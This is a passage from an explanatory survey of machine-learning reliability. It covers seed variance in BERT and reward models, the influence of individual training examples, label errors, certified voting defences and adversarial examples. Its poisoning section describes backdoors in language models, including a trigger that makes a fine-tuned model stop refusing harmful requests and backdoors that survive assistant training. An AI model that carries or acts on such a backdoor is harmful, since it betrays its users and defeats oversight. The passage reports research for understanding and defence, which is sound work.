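The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten networks that classified skin conditions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain this for each of four skin types, and only one test gave a notable result (*p* = 0.03). Across four tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. They describe these statistics as exploratory.

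### One hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out MultiNLI pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

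They then tested the models on HANS, the stress test for the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The results below are for sentence pairs on which that assumption gives the wrong answer.

| Kind of pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 19% | 66% |
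| Extra phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

All 100 models failed similarly on passive sentences. On swapped sentences, some always followed the shortcut and scored 0%, while others usually avoided it, with the best scoring 66%. This well-known range comes from one of the most variable parts of HANS. Five of the test's six main categories gave reasonably consistent results.

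D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, fine-tuning each of five pretrained versions 20 times. Scores on HANS again varied widely and had almost no correlation (0.07) with MultiNLI scores. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. The MultiNLI score was somewhat predictive of performance on a different stress test, which adds spelling mistakes, with correlations of about 0.4.

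They used the same five pretrained versions to make 100 models for each of two other tasks, and measured how far each model relied on gender stereotypes. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. If a model rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", it associates doctors with men. Across many professions, the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the actual share of women in the job ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the correlation there ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different kinds of pronoun system, so changing a seed made about as much difference as changing the method.

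Models that relied less on stereotypes were about as accurate as the others, so accuracy on these tasks does not require the stereotypes. The claim that pretraining seeds matter is less secure because it rests on only five pretrained models. According to the paper, the data also probably violate the assumptions of the statistical test.

### Later evidence

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for a cause in the weights of McCoy and colleagues' models. Blending the weights of two models that both did well on HANS produced a model that also worked, and so did blending two that both did badly. Blends of a good model and a bad one usually had higher loss than either original. The models that did well took account of sentence structure, while those that did badly treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

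In a similar experiment on paraphrases, models deep inside one group became more separated from the other group as training continued, so longer training would not have fixed the models that did badly in new conditions. But Juneja and colleagues found that ordinary test scores differed somewhat between the groups, so these scores may weakly indicate which rule a model has learned.

A model's behaviour in new conditions can keep changing during training even when its test score is stable. In the language experiments of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), training loss and ordinary test accuracy were stable for every seed. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on a rule based on grammatical structure or one based on word order, while others swung between the two throughout training. How the latter behave in new conditions depends on when training stops.

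*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. For each task and model size, the team trained 25 reward models, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Their accuracies on held-out data varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when the team used one reward model to select the best of several generated answers, models with a different pretraining seed gave that answer significantly lower scores. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to make the same mistakes. D'Amour co-wrote the paper, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

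More informative training data can remove the ambiguity. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on problems that require combining steps. With 50 examples of two-step problems, one of three runs failed to learn to combine steps, even though its training loss was low. Failures also occurred with 100 examples but not with 150 or more. Each condition had only three seeds, so the experiment could have missed occasional failures.

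The seed does not always matter so much. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned language models five times on the same data with different seeds and measured how harmful their answers were. The largest gap was between a score of 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another, and part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers. The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed.

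Seed variation affects a comparison between two methods more than it affects either method's score. Suppose two medical imaging methods each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, and a researcher trains each one once. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, even on an infinitely large test set. One method has to lead by about 2.3 points before the chance that it is really no better falls below 5%. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated both seed variation and a limited number of patients in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, and found that a lead had to exceed 3 points to be convincing. They estimated seed variation from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and expect it to be smaller on larger test sets.

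### Choosing by stress test

Choosing the training run with the highest held-out score helps little when the differences in that score are mostly noise. Choosing by stress-test score can work better, because differences in that score often reflect real differences between the models. If the scores of the 50 ResNet-50s followed a bell curve, the best model would still classify only roughly 25% of pixelated images correctly, about 5 points above average.

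D'Amour and colleagues compared this choice with an ensemble. On ordinary ImageNet images, averaging the predictions of several networks easily beat the best single network, but on pixelated images even averaging all 50 did not. The comparison slightly favours the single network, because it was chosen and scored on the same images. Choosing this way also requires knowing what conditions to expect. Accuracy on one kind of damage did not predict accuracy on another well, so the best network for pixelated images may be ordinary on blurred ones.

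Training several models and choosing the best one doesn't help if they all learn the same shortcut. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained networks on collages of four small pictures, such as a handwritten digit and a vehicle, each of which was enough to predict the label. In all the ordinary training runs, the networks used only the digit, the simplest clue. When the digit no longer matched the label, the networks did no better than guessing. So if every run fails in the same way, that doesn't prove that the data and the task are mismatched. The data may allow several rules while training always finds the easiest, in which case D'Amour and colleagues' procedure would miss the problem.

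Teney and colleagues address this by training many classifiers together and penalising them for being sensitive to the same features. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) later reported another deliberate search for different models, this time on gene data. The search found three accurate models that shared none of their most important genes with the models from ten ordinary runs. Changing the seed evidently finds only some of the rules that fit the data.

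Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use unlabelled examples from the new conditions to find rules that differ where it matters. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. Give one network two final layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction.
2. Train both heads to label the training images correctly.
3. At the same time, push their answers on the unlabelled images towards statistical independence.
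4. Ask a person to label a few images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

If the training set shows cows only on grass and camels only on sand, one output head may learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is then enough to show which head to keep. The heads' answers have to be independent, not opposite, because a head that reversed the other's answers would still be using the same feature.

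Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its expected background. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Picking the better of two ordinary networks gave 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. On CelebA, DivDis reached only 55.0%. Just Train Twice, an earlier remedy for shortcuts, reached 81.1% there when group labels were available for choosing its settings, and 40.6% when they were not.

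These methods are also sensitive to the builder's choices. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method that pushes models to disagree on every unlabelled image. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right on half of the unlabelled images, and D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was wrong on all of them. Moving away from the ideal mix lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method lowered it by up to 20 points, and training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. If the shortcut works on all the unlabelled images, as it does in the training set, neither method can help, because the right rule and the shortcut give every image the same label.

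## How few training examples can change what a classifier does?

A few dozen to a few hundred well-chosen training examples often decide whether a classifier gets a particular image right. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, deleting fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to change a typical prediction, and relabelling about 35 had the same effect. Deleting examples at random has far less effect. Networks trained on a random half of the images were still about 90% accurate.

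Any retraining can change predictions by chance, so researchers have to average over many training runs to find out which predictions depend on particular examples.

### Predicting predictions

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, looked for a simple formula that would predict how a network treats one test image from the list of examples in its training set. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if training example *i* is included and 0 if it is left out. The formula, called a datamodel, is

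*m* ≈ θ₀ + θ₁*z*₁ + θ₂*z*₂ + … + θ_d *z*_d

where *d* is the number of available examples and *m* is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network is right when *m* is positive. Each weight θᵢ estimates how much example *i* helps or hurts on this one test image. The team found the weights as follows:

1. Train 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images.
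2. Record the value of *m* that each network gives for the test image.
3. Fit the weights to these results, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

The same networks are used for every test image, so only the last two steps have to be repeated. The linear formula's predictions for new random halves of the data had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual average results, even though training a network is far from linear.

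A datamodel also suggests which training examples to delete to reverse a prediction. Suppose *m* is 3 when the network trains on everything, and the 200 most helpful images have an average weight of 0.015. Deleting those 200 should bring *m* down to zero. Ilyas and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of the most helpful images, retrained, and estimated how many deletions it took for networks to get the test image wrong on average.

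They did this for 300 random test images. For half of them, deleting fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the training set) was enough, though a more detailed passage of the paper gives the figure as 250. For a fifth of the test images, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the result for more than 90% of the 300 images. The search doesn't necessarily find the smallest set of deletions that works, so even fewer may be enough.

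Relabelling a training image affects a classifier more than deleting it. Deleting a picture of a cat removes some evidence that similar pictures show cats, while relabelling it "dog" also adds evidence that they show dogs. For half of the test images, relabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to change the classifier's prediction.

These numbers apply to one test image at a time. Each test image has its own set of influential training images, so deleting a single group of 200 could not make a network misclassify half the test set. The networks were also small, with nine layers, and were trained from random weights in 17 seconds.

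The influential images mostly resembled the target and belonged to its class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 200 deletions can remove 4% of a class, including most of the images a network could learn an unusual pose from. The predictions that depend on fewer than 40 images are more worrying.

### Text classifiers

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, ran a similar search on five text classification tasks with two categories each. They trained linear classifiers, using logistic regression, on either word counts or features from BERT. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the random seed doesn't affect the result, and any change in a prediction comes from a change in the training data.

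They used influence functions instead of training thousands of models. Influence functions use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how a prediction would shift if one example were missing from the training data. They added up the largest estimated shifts until the total should be enough to flip the prediction, then retrained without those examples to check whether it flipped.

| Task | Predictions flipped, word counts | Predictions flipped, BERT features |
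|---|---|---|
| Emotion (joy or sadness) | 91% | 71% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 91% | 68% |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 78% | 72% |
| Hate speech | 60% | 44% |
| Top-graded essays | 11% | 8% |

When the search found a set, it averaged 134 to 569 examples, depending on the task and features, but a few tens were enough for many inputs. The low figures for essays don't prove that those predictions are stable, since the search may have missed some sets.

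In one case, a single training example caused the classifier to wrongly mark a favourable film review as negative. The example was a negative review that began "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", and it shared little with the favourable review beyond a few words. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such findings to contest automated decisions. For example, a student given a poor grade by an essay-marking program could argue that the few training essays behind the grade were irrelevant or wrongly marked. Deleting a small set of examples also overturned some confident predictions, so a classifier's confidence is only a partial guide to which decisions can be challenged this way.

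### Ordinary choices and chance

Developers change their datasets during routine preparation, for instance when they fill in missing values. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, studied how such choices affect predictive multiplicity, which earlier experiments had measured by varying the seed. They trained 100 models to predict income from American census data and kept those that met a fixed standard. Depending on how they filled in the missing values, between 14% and 24% of people received conflicting predictions, while accuracy stayed similar.

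The two ends of that range came from methods designed to reach them. For each missing value, one method chose whichever of five standard replacements made a model least confident, and the other chose the one that made it most confident. The first produced less conflict because harder training data leaves fewer models that meet the fixed standard, and so fewer that can disagree. The main experiments used random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the size of the effect in deep networks is unknown.

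Even an unaltered dataset is partly the result of chance. If a borrower has a 20% probability of missing a payment, the dataset records only whether they missed it. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, asked how much a person's predicted risk would change if these events had turned out differently. They fitted a model, used its probabilities to draw new labels for everyone, refitted the model, and repeated the process many times.

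For a simple case the answer has a formula. If a group of *n* identical people each have probability *p* of missing a payment, and the model learns about them only from each other, the variance of their predicted probability is about

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

With *p* = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 people and 8 points for 25. Chance in the labels therefore most affects people who resemble few others in the data.

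George and colleagues found this pattern in 13 million American home loans, using a model built from decision trees. The standard deviation of the predicted risk was below 1 point for 98% of the loans, but about 15 points for the worst-affected loan. Borrowers who had missed a payment were more likely to have unstable predictions. The method redraws the labels as if the model's own probabilities were correct. In tests on data where the true probabilities were known, it tended to underestimate the instability for some small groups.

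### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for such errors. They flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions and showed each one to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, about half of the flagged examples were mislabeled.

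| Test set | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 1.35% |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 2.90% |
| Amazon product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the examples that the model had not flagged. But "error" covers several things. The workers agreed on a different single label for only 1,428 of ImageNet's 2,916 errors. For another 597, both the original and the suggested label fitted the picture, and for the rest the workers agreed that neither label fitted or could not agree.

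Correcting the test labels did not change how published models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But larger networks reproduced the wrong labels on the mislabelled images more often than smaller ones did, apparently because they had learned the labellers' habits along with the categories. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that an 18-layer network would outperform a 50-layer one on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

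If CIFAR-10's training set has the same error rate as its test set, about 270 of its labels are wrong, nearly eight times the 35 that can reverse a typical prediction. But Ilyas and colleagues chose all 35 to change the prediction for one image, while accidental errors are spread over the whole dataset. Earlier researchers had concluded that deep networks cope well with scattered errors. However, Northcutt and colleagues found that most real errors were systematic confusions between similar categories, so they are more likely to affect images near the boundary between two such categories.

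### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy, make it mislabel one particular input, or install a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen, in which case it gives the response the attacker wants.

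The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined the risk to companies that pay others to train their networks or start from downloaded ones. One of its examples was a handwritten-digit classifier that did well on the customer's own test data and misbehaved only on inputs the attacker had chosen.

A backdoor is in effect a planted shortcut. Its trigger predicts the label in the examples where it appears but has nothing to do with the task, like the metal markers on hospital X-rays. Those markers also appeared in the held-out images, and researchers could find them by studying the data. A backdoor trigger is normally absent from the held-out test set, so it doesn't change the test score, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't design a stress test for it.

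*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports that 32 poisoned images among ImageNet's 1.28 million gave a network a backdoor that worked on 70% of test images when the trigger was conspicuous. With a barely visible trigger, 384 poisoned images had almost no effect, and 1,281 produced a success rate of 67%.

An attacker also has to get the examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this is feasible for datasets gathered from the web. They examined ten popular datasets and found that the contents of many can change after the curators have approved them, because the datasets are not published as fixed collections. Datasets with billions of examples are also too large to inspect by hand. They estimated that an attacker could have affected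 up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia in a training snapshot, though at the time they knew of no real attack on such a dataset. They proposed countermeasures, including checks that downloaded content matches what the curators saw, and delays that give moderators time to undo malicious edits.

### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, such as 0.1%. This made large language models look relatively safe, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and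 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained every combination with three seeds. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply over 600 times as much text.

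The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A plausible reason is that clean documents don't include the trigger, so adding more of them supplies no counterexamples to the backdoor. By contrast, adding images of cows on sand to a dataset weakens the association between cows and grass.

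The experiments covered only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and more complex ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that they can, and that they persist more strongly in larger models, at least between 0.6 and 4 billion weights.

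General damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matched models trained on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was approximately

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

where ε is the share of corrupted text and *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and stage of training. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. Because the share matters here, adding clean data does dilute the harm.

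In a simple theory, the exponent *a* would be 2. Corruption moves the weights away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its lowest point, it increases with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in language, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

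### Splitting the data and voting

Filtering out suspicious examples helps only if the filter recognises them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a defence whose guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, provided there are few enough of them:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
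2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Give each new input to all *k* networks and return the label with the most votes.

Suppose 100 networks vote 70 to 30 for "cat" over "dog". An attacker who adds or deletes one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. It takes 20 such changes to produce a tie. In general, the prediction is safe against

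⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

additions or deletions, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The 70–30 vote is safe against 20 changes, or 19 if ties go to "dog".

Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it deletes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore survives only about 10 arbitrary alterations. For attackers who can change labels but not images, Levine and Feizi offer a variant that ignores labels when dividing the data. Each relabelling then affects only one part, so the vote survives about 20 relabellings.

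The proof holds even if training is unstable. One extra example may set off the amplification seen in the one-bit experiments and produce a completely different network, but that network still has only one vote. The other 99 networks must come out exactly as before, so Levine and Feizi make training deterministic by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random seed.

This method lowers accuracy because each network learns from a small fraction of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes to the training data under which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to still receive the correct label.

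| Dataset and type of change | Parts | Accuracy | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs, additions and deletions | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, relabelling only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, relabelling only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

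More parts allow a larger guarantee in principle, up to *k*/2, but on CIFAR-10 the networks became so inaccurate that their votes were divided and the guarantee shrank. With 50 parts, each network trained on about 1,000 images and was right only 56% of the time. The relabelling variant avoids most of this loss because all its networks share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. This variant offers no protection if the attacker can change the images.

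Levine and Feizi's guarantee of nine changes on CIFAR-10 means that no attack with fewer changes can succeed. The 200 deletions that Ilyas and colleagues needed for a typical image worked against an ordinary network, but a better search might find a smaller set. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the guarantee is weak.

On harder tasks the cost is severe. Wang and Feizi tested the method on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

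| Number of parts | Accuracy | Largest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 52.5% | none |
| 3 | 35.9% | 1 change |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3 changes |
| 16 | 18.3% | 8 changes |

Splitting the data three ways protected against a single added or deleted image but lowered accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Computing time was less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks and trained all 16 in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, though predictions took longer.

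In practice the vote resists far more poisoning than the guarantee covers, since one poisoned image is rarely enough to corrupt a network. With 16 parts the guarantee covers at most 8 changes, but the conspicuous backdoor from 32 poisoned images worked on only 23% of test images, compared with 70% without the vote. With 128 poisoned images the benefit was mostly gone, and the backdoor worked on 84% of test images instead of 95%. The vote did better against the barely visible trigger. Even with 3,843 poisoned images, that trigger worked on 2% of test images instead of 81%.

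*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several of the voting networks in a structured way. Redesigning the vote further may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers an unproved conjecture which implies that both voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient training method. If the conjecture is right, better guarantees would have to come mainly from networks that can learn a task from fewer examples, because builders could then split the data into more parts with less loss of accuracy.

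## Why do tiny changes to an input flip the prediction?

Ordinary training does not penalise a network for reacting to changes that people cannot see. Someone who knows the network can therefore make thousands of such changes, one for each pixel value, that all push the prediction the same way. On CIFAR-10, this cuts an ordinary network's accuracy from about 95% to zero. A network retrained with a new seed has the same kind of weakness. Developers can train networks to resist such changes, but even the best of these networks fail on about a quarter of the images.

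### Searching for the worst change

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took an image *x* that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label *t*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *t*

Here *f* is the label the network gives, and every pixel value must stay within its normal range. An exact solution is usually too hard to find, but an approximate search found a barely visible change for every network and every image tested.

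Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier's accuracy was still 51%.

Some of the changes also fooled networks they were not designed for. A narrower network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool another network, compared with 5% of digits altered by random noise more than four times as strong. Some changes also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. Adversarial examples therefore can't all be accidents of a single training run. Either the data or the training procedure must produce weaknesses that many networks share.

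### Many small pushes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that simple addition is enough to explain the effect. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If someone shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by

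(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

In two-class logistic regression, lowering the score by 5.9 turns a 95% probability into about 5%. If the shifts had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel. With every weight 0.01 in size, the standard deviation of their total would be (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, which is almost 400 times smaller than 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. To test the idea, they calculated the gradient of the loss once for each image and shifted every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. This method would often fail if the loss curved sharply. With shifts of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which people could still read, one network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

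Ensembles, which make predictions much steadier across seeds, gave little protection against tiny input changes. An ensemble of twelve networks trained with different seeds misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the changes targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when they targeted one member.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear account. Many networks are built from linear pieces joined at angles, and the paper's method finds exactly where those pieces meet along a line between two inputs. The line from an image to its adversarial copy crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction, which rules out the assumption that both images lie on the same piece. But the sum above doesn't need that assumption, because a score can rise fairly steadily across many small pieces. More importantly, the linear account doesn't explain why training makes a network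 sensitive to these particular directions.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are sensitive to these directions because the directions contain real information about the label. A toy example shows how an informative pattern can also be invisible and easy to reverse. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and each of an image's 3,072 values contains 0.01*y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sign of this noisy signal in any one value matches the label only 52% of the time. Averaging over all the values reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.0036, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.7% of the time. No person would notice the pattern, but shifting every value by 0.03 against the label reverses it.

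Ilyas and colleagues call a feature *f* useful if it is positively correlated with the label, meaning that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. A feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after the worst permitted change to each input. The average used as a feature in the toy example is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features. Unlike the shortcuts described earlier, such as a hospital's metal markers, the non-robust features are invisible and may keep predicting the label until someone tampers with the input.

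Their best-known experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain useful features:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.
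5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The training set looks mislabelled to people, yet the new network trained on it classified ordinary images with good accuracy. The training images labelled "cat" had mainly the small alteration in common, so the alteration must have contained something that also helps identify real cats.

A second experiment changed the data and kept the training method fixed, so differences between the resulting networks came from the data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to preserve only the features used by a network that already resisted adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant. When they preserved the features used by an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

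In one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also added faint traces of visible features, and found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. These traces can't be the whole explanation, because Ilyas and colleagues also produced a network that worked on ordinary images when the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a "cat". A network that relied on visible features would have called ordinary dogs cats and failed the test.

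In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and the network still worked on correctly labelled images. Wallace argued that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. The new network may partly be copying that other model, although the other model had itself learned from real images.

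In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not rely on useful features. A new network trained on them learns nothing that works on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but argue that useful but fragile features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of example and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

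The invisible patterns may also be less useful than the relabelling experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they are much less useful than ordinary features for training methods that learn from images without labels. This suggests that the patterns' usefulness depends on the training method as well as on the images.

### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons, but the patterns then have to overlap. Suppose the pattern for "truck" overlaps by 0.1 with the patterns for 100 other features. An ordinary picture activates only a few of those features, so they barely affect the truck reading. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the truck reading,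 as much as activating the truck feature itself at a strength of 1.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small artificial networks where the overlap could be controlled. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, the most damaging changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps.

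The training data partly determined how the networks' features overlapped. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained with different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of adversarial changes carried over from one network to another. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% carried over.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced the final features of CIFAR-10 networks through a narrow layer. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an adversarial change affected the other classes' scores with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

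Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think the main cause may be superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial changes, and training the networks to resist such changes reduced superposition. An indirect measure suggested that this training also reduces superposition in an 18-layer ImageNet network. But no one can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so how much it contributes to the vulnerability of real networks is unknown.

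Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They sampled inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence. These inputs varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the region the network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will be close to it.

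Across 18 networks, the more resistant ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, although even the most resistant had about 250. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the number of dimensions may partly measure how close the region is, which it was supposed to explain. The team made each sample by adjusting random noise until the network was confident. If only a slight adjustment was needed, the samples would still vary in nearly as many dimensions as the noise.

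### Training against the worst case

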